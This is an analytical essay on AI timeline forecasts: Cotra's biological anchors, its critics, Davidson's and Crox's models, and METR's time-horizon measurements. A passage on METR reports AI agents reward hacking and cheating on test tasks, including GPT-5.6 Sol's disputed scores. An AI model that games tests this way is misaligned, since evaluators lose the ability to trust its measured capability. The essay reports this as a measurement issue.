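People also accuse forecasters of choosing dates to suit themselves. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, lists two such accusations in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. One is that forecasters put AGI far enough off that nobody can check the prediction, and the other is that they put it close enough for AI to save them from dying. These biases would push the date in opposite directions, so they give no reason to move a forecast either way without evidence about which is stronger.

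### Does it all depend on hardware?

The blogger nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's long report rested on a single assumption, that hardware would keep improving as it had under Moore's law. If computation gets cheaper indefinitely, someone will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to simulate evolution.

Cotra's inputs support this. If hardware prices had stopped falling in 2025 and everything else had gone as she expected, the median training run for the medium-horizon anchor would still cost about $75 trillion after all the algorithmic progress she allowed for. A budget of 1% of the largest economy, growing at 3% a year, would not cover that until about 2220, whereas with her forecast of hardware prices it would cover the run by about 2044.

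Alexander replies that every forecast has background conditions, such as no asteroid hitting the Earth, and that a model can still usefully estimate when something will happen if they hold. This is only partly convincing, because nobody had a particular reason to expect an asteroid, whereas the future of Moore's law was an open question in 2020, and Cotra herself distrusted her price forecasts for the years after 2040. So far this weakness has not hurt her forecast. Hardware kept improving, and Alexander thinks AGI is now on track to arrive before the trend breaks down.

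He does accept nostalgebraist's broader point that a complicated calculation can depend on one or two inputs that its author had to guess. Nostalgebraist had remarked, almost in passing, that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress rested on very little research. Her most serious error turned out to be in that forecast.

### A bound or a best guess?

Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, agrees with most of what critics say about the method's weaknesses. He thinks it almost certain that nobody will build TAI by the brute-force method used in the calculation. He expects narrow systems to prove useful first and to attract money, data and attention. These would lead to broader systems, until some combination of them could automate enough scientific work to be transformative, perhaps without there ever being a single giant training run.

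He finds the calculation useful anyway, because it limits how late TAI is likely to be. By 2060, on Cotra's trends, a project could afford roughly the largest training run anyone can imagine needing, and researchers would have had about forty years to find something cheaper. He would be "mildly surprised" if TAI had not arrived by then. On most subjects he would translate that phrase into a probability of 60–65%, but he thinks that dramatic claims carry a burden of proof, so he lowers it to 50%. He also gives a range for each date, outside which he would struggle to see where another person was coming from:

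| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he could sympathise with |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

The argument supports the lower ends of these ranges better than the upper ends. If a brute-force method would work by 2060, that is a reason to doubt people who expect TAI much later, but not people who expect a more efficient method by 2030. Karnofsky more or less concedes this in his reply to Yudkowsky, where he says that Cotra's report gives people who expect TAI soon on other grounds no affirmative argument for changing their minds. His case against early dates rested mainly on the burden of proof. The 50% ceiling for 2036 has held up worst, now that people are discussing much earlier dates.

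Even treating Cotra's date as an upper bound depends on brute force being able to work at all. Yudkowsky thought it probably couldn't, while Karnofsky thought something not too far from the GPT design probably could. In his own dialogue, Yudkowsky includes the objection that if brute force wouldn't work, Cotra's date could as easily be too early as too late, so he can't call it predictably late. He grants this and makes two separate claims instead. He thinks the biological method tells us very little, and he expects AGI sooner than Cotra did for other reasons.

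The bounding argument doesn't justify treating 2052 as a median, however. Cotra knew that a quicker route could make her date too late and that obstacles she had left out could make it too early. She judged that these two errors were close enough in size to treat the result as a rough central estimate. Nothing in the calculation supports that judgment, and people who quoted "2052" as a prediction were unknowingly relying on it.

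### The argument reopens in 2026

Alexander returned to the dispute in February 2026 and sided with Cotra on most of the method. He argued that AI had improved mainly because companies built enormous data centres, and that better algorithms had acted as a multiplier on computation, as she had assumed. He sees only two sharp changes in the history of modern AI. The first came around 2010, when training runs began to grow faster, which Cotra already knew. The second came in 2024, when developers introduced *test-time compute*, which lets a model spend more computation on each answer. He doesn't think this is the kind of upheaval that Yudkowsky had predicted.

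His critics think it is that kind. By one critic's estimate, GPT-5 took less than about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, while each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. If so, much of the recent progress came from a source that Cotra had left out. One defender of Cotra answered that the boost from longer reasoning is limited, because a model that reasons for long enough costs more than hiring a person.

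Neither Cotra nor Yudkowsky has been clearly right about this. The leading systems are still large neural networks that learn by gradual adjustment, the broad approach that Cotra extrapolated and that Yudkowsky expected to be replaced if AGI took until 2040. But training computation alone has become a poorer measure of what a system can do, which is a milder version of what Yudkowsky warned about.

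The odder anchors were disputed separately. Alexander says that the highest and lowest roughly cancel, so keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same answer. This slightly overstates the agreement, because the medium-horizon anchor alone gives a date about eight years before Cotra's median. That gap is small compared with the fifty years between the lifetime and evolution anchors, but it would have made a noticeable difference to anyone planning around the date. In 2022 Alexander had tried changing several inputs together. He gave the lifetime anchor more weight, cut the spending cap to a tenth of Cotra's, and altered the rates of economic growth, algorithmic progress and hardware progress. The median moved only to about 2065. But some of those changes push the date earlier and others push it later, so we can learn little from the small net change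 about how much each one matters.

One critic objects to relying on errors to cancel out. Suppose a government economist forecasts growth of 2.5%, with a 10% chance that the Second Coming ends all economic activity and a 10% chance that aliens arrive and make everyone rich. The extremes cancel, but the prime minister would still have doubts about the 2.5%. Rough estimates often work when the errors are modest. If five guesses are each wrong by a factor of two, in random directions, their product is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. But the critic argues that this doesn't work when one of the guesses has nothing to do with the answer. Averaging several such guesses doesn't help either.

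Alexander's evidence doesn't really answer that objection. He shows that computation was a good measure of progress, but Cotra also needed a threshold, the amount of computation at which AI becomes transformative, and she took only the threshold from biology. AI hasn't reached it yet, so nobody knows whether she put it in the right place. Alexander says that the anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it feels as though it still has to go, but a feeling about the remaining distance is weak evidence.

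He also argues that AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, so the short-horizon anchor must be wrong. This confuses the length of task a finished system can complete with the amount of experience it needs for each lesson during training, which is what Cotra's horizon refers to. If models that learned mostly by predicting the next word can now do tasks that take people hours, training with short horizons may produce more capable models than she expected.

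Cotra's framework can be used without calculating the answer from biology. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, wrote in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that he entered his own probabilities for how much computation TAI would take. He let the six anchors inform his guess but didn't use them as a formula, and he thought that any reasonable forecast would need something like her framework. Yudkowsky would say that this only makes the guess easier to see, but that is still an improvement, because other people can then argue about it.

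The critics also argue that Yudkowsky was closer to the truth. He was closer on direction, and Alexander agrees. Yudkowsky had reasoned that either deep learning would pay off quickly or people would find something better long before 2050, and so far the first seems to be happening. It is harder to credit him for timing, because he declined to name a median year in the essay and admitted only that he behaved like someone whose median was well before 2050. People know how wrong Cotra's numbers were because she published them for anyone to check.

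## Which inputs were wrong, and what date do corrected ones give?

Cotra began correcting her own inputs within two years. In August 2022 she moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She also gave 15% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. The increase from 15% to 35% roughly triples the odds, so she was treating what she had learned since 2020 as about three times as likely if TAI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

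The largest change was in what she thought a transformative model had to do. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost anything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it might be enough to automate most AI research and engineering, because those systems could then help build the broader ones. If people would need ten years to build an AI scientist, AI systems that sped up the work tenfold would shorten that to one year. A model that automates only AI research can presumably also be smaller than one that automates every field.

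The first transformative model can probably also learn from shorter tasks. Cotra had seen no sign since 2020 that training a model to learn unfamiliar skills efficiently took less computation than she had thought, but she no longer believed that the first transformative models would need that ability. Coding models that learned slowly, from enormous amounts of code, might be transformative by speeding up AI research. She therefore gave weight to the possibility that training TAI takes about as much computation as training a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. This cuts the requirement roughly thirtyfold from her short-horizon anchor, because a language model gets feedback about once per subjective second, while the anchor had assumed an average of about 32 seconds.

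One reader objected that labour may not be the bottleneck in AI research. Some of the fastest recent gains on benchmarks had come from fairly simple methods and a lot of computation, and automated researchers would need the same scarce computers as human researchers.

Cotra also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. Correcting only that error makes the medium-horizon training run affordable in about 2040 instead of 2044.

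A discovery about training data lengthened the forecast instead. Cotra's formula made the data requirement grow a little more slowly than the number of parameters. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that the two should grow in proportion, which meant that developers could get better models from the same computation. But Cotra fixed the size of the model by comparison with a brain and then worked out how much data a model of that size needs, so in her framework the finding increased the computation needed for TAI. A commenter found it strange that a more efficient way to scale should lengthen a forecast. It is strange, and it suggests that brain size was the wrong thing to hold fixed.

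Another commenter noticed that Cotra's new probabilities came to almost 4% a year between 2036 and 2040 but only 1% a year in the following decade. She defended the drop, though not its exact timing. She argued that while companies are rapidly increasing their spending, there is a good chance each year that a new training run will be large enough to produce TAI. If the boom ends without TAI, computation will grow more slowly, and so will the probability of TAI.

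### AI that speeds up AI research

Cotra's original calculation extended each trend separately and left out any help AI might give to its own development. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) added that feedback. Its model tracks *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. As effective compute rises, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, including research to improve chips and algorithms. Those improvements raise effective compute again, and the growing value of AI attracts more investment.

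Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. His median estimate for the time between the two was only three years. He also assumed that each doubling of software research effort gives about 1.25 doublings of efficiency, so efficiency gains can speed up further gains once AI supplies most of the effort.

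According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, this feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. In early 2026, Alexander thought self-improvement had barely begun to have an effect, so it can't explain why AI had progressed so much faster than Cotra expected. In Davidson's model, too, AI's help makes little difference to the overall pace until AI is doing most of the research.

### What Cotra assumed and what happened

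The better explanation is that ordinary inputs grew faster than either Cotra or Davidson assumed. In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's data, and most of the comparison also applies to Cotra's. Her column below gives the yearly growth she assumed after 2025.

| Input | Cotra, after 2025 | Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | 1.4x | About 2.5x |
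| FLOP per dollar | 1.3x | 1.35x to 1.6x |
| Training compute | 1.9x | 3.6x to 4x |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.2x to 1.4x | About 3x |
| Effective compute | 2.3x to 2.6x | 10.7x to 12x |

**Spending.** Alexander thinks Cotra forecast spending well, which is fair for the years up to 2025. She expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released early that year, cost about $400 million to train. But she expected spending growth to slow after 2025, so the gap between the yearly rates in the table is larger than the error in her 2025 forecast.

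**Hardware prices.** Her rate of improvement was close to the measured one, although she started from the wrong level.

She had no separate input for the **length of training runs**. Developers have been training each leading model for longer, which adds to training compute even if the number of chips stays the same.

The large error was in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. If the compute requirement falls threefold each year, it falls about 240-fold in five years, compared with less than sixfold at the rate Cotra used for the medium-horizon anchor.

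The forecast date depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, and the medium-horizon anchor is nearly twelve orders of magnitude higher. Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. A gap of twelve orders of magnitude closes in about 22 years at 3.6-fold growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold.

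However, the 3.6 looks like a mistake. Alexander gives the same figure for the actual growth of physical training compute, before any allowance for algorithms. Cotra's own rates after 2025 multiply to at most about 2.6, and Crox gives 2.5 for Davidson's model. At 2.6x a year, the same gap takes 29 years to close. Counting from 2020 gives 2049, which is much closer to Cotra's published median than the 2042 implied by Alexander's figure.

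### How one study set the rate

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown did the image-recognition study that Cotra relied on. They retrained six systems until each matched AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. Their halving time of 16 months means progress of about 1.7x a year.

Cotra assumed a slower rate for two reasons. Large groups of researchers could work directly on a narrow benchmark like this one, but nobody could test whether a new method reduced the compute needed to train a transformative model, since no such model existed. A transformative model might also need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and movement. These reasons are sensible, and she said that some readers would prefer to adjust the figure the other way.

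If the true rate is 3x a year, about three-quarters of the shortfall for the medium-horizon anchor (measured in orders of magnitude) came from the image-recognition figure, and the rest came from Cotra's cautious adjustment to it. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, with most of the simple improvements already found, while many more remained at the frontier. Cotra chose the longest and cleanest series in the study, which happened to be a slow one. The same study had reported faster gains for some language and game-playing systems.

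Marius Hobbhahn, later of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, identified this problem in 2022. He argued that language models were progressing faster than image recognition, and that Cotra had left out improvements in the software that runs AI chips. He also thought a transformative model could use less computation per second than a brain, whereas Cotra had assumed it would use ten times as much, and he gave less weight to the evolution and genome anchors. His adapted version of her model had a median of 2036. He still assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every 1.3 to 1.6 years, roughly half the speed that Epoch AI later measured. By December 2023 his median for AGI was 2030 or earlier.

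Hobbhahn complained more generally that the model was overconfident. Cotra used wide distributions for the amount of computation TAI would need, but for each anchor she entered the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress as single numbers. The output therefore reflects her uncertainty about how much computation is needed, but almost none of her uncertainty about how fast hardware and algorithms will improve. With no limit on the total gain from algorithms, the medium-horizon run becomes affordable in about 2042 if they halve the requirement every two years, and in about 2032 if they cut it to a third every year. Allowing for both rates would have put more probability on the early years, since her model gave TAI only about an 8% chance of arriving before 2030. Alexander suspects that a formal sensitivity analysis with uncertain rates would also have shown her which input deserved more of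 her time.

### Where 2030 comes from

Alexander says that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. This is true only if her limit on the total gain from algorithms is also removed. For the medium-horizon anchor, algorithms already reach the 1,000-fold limit before the training run is affordable, so faster progress would reach the limit sooner but leave the date at 2044. The dates for the long-horizon and evolution anchors don't move either.

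Without the limit on algorithmic progress, gains of 3x a year make the medium-horizon run affordable in about 2032, or about 2030 if physical training compute also grows 3.6-fold a year after 2025. The 2030 date requires algorithms to have cut the compute requirement about 80,000-fold since 2020, and the run would cost around $200 billion. Cotra expected progress to stop at a total gain of 1,000-fold. At 3x a year, the gain would have passed that point during 2026, so there is little evidence yet on whether progress continues at that rate beyond it.

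The date people usually quote, 2030, is Crox's, and he reached it in a different way. He started with a version of Davidson's model that gave a date of 2040 for AI able to automate the whole economy, and made two changes to it.

| Change to the model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| A lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

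By Crox's own account, Epoch AI's numbers explain only part of the shift to the new date, although Alexander's summary attributes the date to them. Those numbers move the model's estimate to late 2034, and the rest of the shift comes from cutting the effective compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

Crox calculated the lower figure from what AI could already do. He estimated that the leading systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the work in AI research and development, and that they had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. Davidson's estimates imply that getting from 2.5% to 100% takes a little over five more orders of magnitude of effective compute. Crox admitted that the 2.5% was hard to support with data. His evidence included interviews with AI researchers and a benchmark on which AI systems did as well as human researchers who had about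 four hours. The 10²⁷ is also partly a guess, because he had to infer the size of some commercial models from their prices.

Crox then built three scenarios outside Davidson's simulation. In the central one, which allows for some slowdown in both hardware and algorithms, full automation arrives in 2027 or 2028. The conservative scenario assumes a serious slowdown and a requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP, and full automation arrives in about 2035. He gives 2030 as the mean. His aggressive scenario had AI automating every task by the end of 2026, which has not happened.

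"Corrected inputs give about 2030" is a reasonable summary of Crox's result if the inputs include a new guess about the requirement. The measured inputs alone support the early to middle 2030s, at least in Davidson's model.

These dates also leave out most of the outside factors that could delay AI. *Updating my AI timelines*, an essay from late 2022, gives a median of 2037 from its author's separate model, but an overall median of 2047 after allowing for regulation, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that the whole approach was wrong.

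### How fast do algorithms improve?

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates that support the figure of 3x a year. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is 2.8x a year. Gundlach and colleagues got about 3x from the falling price of using open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed about 4x in 2025.

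Other measurements are very different. In December 2025 the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggested that the rate might be as high as 60x a year for "catch-up" progress, meaning the fall in the computation needed to match an ability that some model has already reached. That estimate is sensitive to a few models, and dropping two data points reduces it to about 44x. It also leaves out many commercial models because nobody outside the companies knows how much computation they used.

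A rate of 60x can't simply replace the 3x in Cotra's calculation. Combined with the measured growth in physical compute, it would have closed a gap of twelve orders of magnitude in about five years, making TAI affordable around 2025. Catch-up progress may be much faster than progress towards abilities that no model has, in which case the measurement is weak evidence about TAI. Or TAI may require much more compute than the medium-horizon anchor implies.

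There may be no single rate of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI distinguishes innovations that help models of every size from those that help mainly large ones. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a steady range, sped up the small networks of 2016 and is still in common use. Multi-query attention, a way of saving memory, seemed to offer little in tests on small models in 2019 but became valuable as models grew. An experiment on small models would therefore miss some of the gains, and a forecaster who measures progress at one scale can't safely apply the result to a training run many orders of magnitude larger. It is also hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data.

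Algorithmic progress may depend on hardware too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that new algorithms come from experiments, which also use computation. If that is right, a shortage of chips or money would slow both parts of effective compute. The paper notes that the assumption is contestable, since it rules out a runaway improvement in software alone.

The present growth in spending can't last much longer. Crox thought it could continue until around 2030, when data centres for a single leading company might cost something like $600 billion. While effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, an error of one order of magnitude in the compute requirement changes the date by only about a year, compared with more than two years at Cotra's rates. Uncertainty about the exact requirement therefore hardly matters if the current boom can reach it, but if the requirement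 is a few orders of magnitude beyond that, the wait could be much longer than the recent trend suggests.

The requirement is still the weakest input. David Schneider-Joseph, in a comment that Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*, pointed out that Cotra had estimated how far AI lagged behind the brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, whatever the state of machine learning. Crox's method is better in this respect because evidence about current systems can change it, but it depends on Davidson's guess about how much harder the remaining tasks are. The AI Futures Project has also stopped using the brain to estimate the requirement. Its model sets the effective compute needed for an automated coder by extrapolating from the length of programming tasks AI can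 already complete.

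## What dates follow from extending measured trends in AI capability?

In 2020 nobody had a good way to measure how far AI was from being transformative, so Cotra had to guess. Forecasters now have several years of measurements, and many simply extend the trend. The measure they use most is the *time horizon*, which the research non-profit METR introduced in March 2025. It is the length of task that an AI completes with a stated reliability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. The measure probably caught on because a month of programming work is much easier to picture than 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

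### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, and times them as they try to finish each task as quickly as they can. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* usually defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, but uses expert estimates for some tasks. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score.

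An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for *reward hacks*, in which the agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR then fits a curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The agent fails more often as tasks get longer, and its 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. The curve has a simple form:

**odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β**

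Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β determines how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, the odds are one to one.

METR originally estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong). These figures imply a β of about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 roughly a one in four chance of completing an eight-hour task. Taken literally, the same curve implies a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

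A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. When an agent can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. The AI's even chance of success applies across tasks of that length, not to each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to the task, so they work more like freelancers than like engineers who know the project.

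### The trend and where it leads

METR's readings have risen quickly. The table uses the larger set of tasks that METR adopted in January 2026, called Time Horizon 1.1.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
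| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours |

GPT-5's time horizon rose from 137 to 214 minutes when METR changed the test tasks, so a single measurement is less reliable than the trend. These figures come from METR's January table. In March, METR corrected a mistake, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The January data gave 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Later estimates by other groups are mostly around four months.

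Sixteen hours must double 3.4 times to reach a working month (about 167 hours) and 7 times to reach a working year (about 2,000 hours).

| Doubling time | Until a month of work | Until a year of work |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 14 months | 28 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 49 months |

In March 2026, METR estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. If the horizon starts at 16 hours and doubles every four months, it reaches a month of work in May 2027 and a year of work in July 2028. If it doubles every seven months, the dates are March 2028 and April 2030. All of these dates could be somewhat late. If the true horizon was already 32 hours, the first two would come four months earlier and the last two seven months earlier.

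The choice between the fast and slow rates depends on why growth sped up in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay that followed the January update, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. It expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and rewards success, takes up a sizable share of developers' computation. Developers can increase this training much faster than they add chips while its share is small, but after that it can grow only about as fast as their total computation. Even so, the essay treats the current rate as a sign that AGI may be close, with a median estimate of about three years.

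The dates in the table are for when AI might have a 50% chance of completing month-long or year-long versions of the tasks METR uses, not for when TAI might arrive. Those tasks are mostly software tasks.

### The longest readings are the least reliable

METR has few tasks long enough to test the latest models. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged set as "nearly saturated", and since May its public chart has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If a model can do nearly everything in the set, its 50% point depends on a handful of hard tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve. METR (2026) described the March correction as one example of how sensitive the results had become. The mistake was in *regularization*, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely, and it affected earlier models less. The error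 matters little for forecasting, since a 20% change in the horizon moves an extrapolated date by only five or six weeks at a four-month doubling time.

Cheating can make a much larger difference. METR's June 2026 results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated the runs in which the model cheated. The higher figure is about 25 times the lower one, or 4.6 doublings, which would take 18 months at the four-month rate and 32 months at the seven-month rate. The scoring decision therefore shifts a forecast by more than the choice between those two rates shifts the date at which AI could do a month of work. METR did not consider these figures robust. A forecaster who started from the higher one would conclude that AI could already do a month of work.

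Equal multiples of human time also may not be equally hard steps for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, but outside that range it rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

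This means that some of the apparent progress between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet required little improvement in ability. But the flat stretch doesn't explain the recent speed-up, because the rise from 60 minutes to about 12 hours in a single year happened entirely above it.

On 20 November 2026 METR published new results that include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, fairly describes the whole year. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models do worse on tasks that require judgment than on coding. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models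 were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can in much of coding and mathematics. But it may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. A computer could check the answers to nearly all of METR's original tasks, so the original trend may have tracked the abilities that were improving fastest.

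### From benchmark tasks to real work

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a day's work in an ordinary job. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that a computer can't score. In METR's follow-up work, agents did substantially worse when people judged the overall quality of the results than when automatic tests scored them. METR also expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

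Real work inside AI companies now provides a partial check on the benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete actual research tasks on their own.

| Human time the task would take | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents still succeeded slightly less than half the time on tasks of two to four hours, months after METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours on its own tasks. The type of work mattered at least as much as its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

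In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data like these to argue that forecasters have been badly misled. He estimates that 80% horizons on METR-style measures are 33 to 41 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and Google. He also says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

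He is right about the gap, but the claim about growth depends heavily on the 80% standard. Fitting METR's type of curve to OpenAI's four percentages gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, doubling every five months. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, which is hardly any growth. This is a crude calculation from two groups of tasks, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range that OpenAI reported. Still, it suggests that agents are getting much better at hard tasks while continuing to fail at a persistent share of easier ones.

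The reliability required depends on the job. A 50% success rate is useful if someone can easily check the result and try again. If a mistake is serious or hard to notice, even 80% is too low. For GPT-5, the 80% horizon was 5.5 times shorter than the 50% horizon. If that ratio held, a forecaster who required 80% reliability would get dates later than one who required 50%, by about 10 months at a four-month doubling time or 17 months at a seven-month one.

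A constant ratio between AI performance on benchmarks and on real work would also only delay the forecast. Even a factor of 40 is 5.3 doublings, which would take 21 months at one doubling every four months. Slower improvement on real work than on benchmarks would be more serious, because the delay would keep growing.

### How long a horizon is long enough?

To get a date from a time horizon, a forecaster has to choose the task length that would mark the event. The AI Futures Project has made the most detailed attempt. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, relied partly on an early model of this kind. In June 2025, a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of that model.

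titotal's main target was a version of the model in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With this rule the horizon becomes infinite after a fixed time, whatever it is today. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months. All the doublings together, however many there are, then take 45 months. An AI that starts with a 15-minute horizon reaches a month of work in about 28 months, and one that starts with a one-second horizon, 900 times shorter, gets there in about 39. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the worse start would cost 44 months instead of 11. The date therefore depended much less on what AI could currently do than a reader would have expected.

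titotal also objected that there was little evidence for this type of curve, and that a curve the forecasters had shown in public did not match the one in their model. Eli Lifland, who had led much of the modelling, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but he defended the idea of faster-than-exponential growth. If AI eventually outdoes people at tasks of every length, its horizon has no finite value, and steady doubling never gets there.

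That is a reasonable argument that the curve must bend upward at some point if AI eventually outdoes people at everything, but it doesn't establish when. METR compared several curves on models released up to March 2025 and found that a plain exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity on a fixed date. Those data neither support nor rule out a later bend.

The group's newer model, the AI Futures Model, appeared around the beginning of 2026. It simulates the growth of effective compute from trends in hardware, human research effort and AI's own contribution to research. The time horizon rises with effective compute, and the automated coder arrives when the horizon reaches a required length. From then on, AI increasingly speeds up its own development, as in Davidson's model.

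Kokotajlo, who directs the AI Futures Project, initially required an 80% horizon of three years. In April 2026 he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The change removes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the four-month doubling time he was then using. His judgment may be sensible, but no measurement shows that one year is the right length.

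The date also depends on the rest of the model. For instance, an AI with an 80% horizon of two hours is about ten doublings short of a working year. At the four-month rate, ten doublings take 40 months, which leads from early 2026 to mid-2029. Kokotajlo's median in April 2026 was mid-2028, about a year earlier than a plain exponential would give with his requirement.

### Coding speed-ups and revenue

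The project came to see the required horizon as a serious weakness. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder. They added two other ways of setting the requirement.

The one they prefer is *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the amount above 1:

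**months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]**

Kokotajlo's medians in August were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. With these values, the formula gives about 21 months, or May 2028. A required uplift of 32, the median in the full model, would add less than four months. The present uplift matters much more, because the formula uses only the part above 1. If AI made programmers 1.04 times as fast, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo thought plausible, the formula would give the spring of 2030.

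That low figure comes from a METR study that found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought the results were too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported that their uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. This would mean a doubling about every two months, or every three and a half after correcting for an unusually strong model. But the earlier figure was the median among some of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding agent, and the later one was a geometric mean, so they are not strictly comparable. The AI Futures Project also suspects that employees overestimate how much AI helps them, although a constant exaggeration would distort the growth rate less than the level.

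The other new method extrapolates from revenue. The leading AI developer's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and the index has recently gained about 15 points a year. The forecasters extend this relationship to the revenue they would expect from a company that had just built an automated coder. They assume revenue growth will slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. Revenue is easy to count, but besides capability it depends on profit margins and how much computation a company reserves for its customers.

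The time-horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, which surprised the forecasters and made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is some evidence for the dates, since he says he chose the inputs without first calculating the results. But the methods aren't independent, because the same people chose the inputs and each method extends a trend from the same boom in AI spending. If that boom ended, all three forecasts would be too early.

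### How the forecasts have fared

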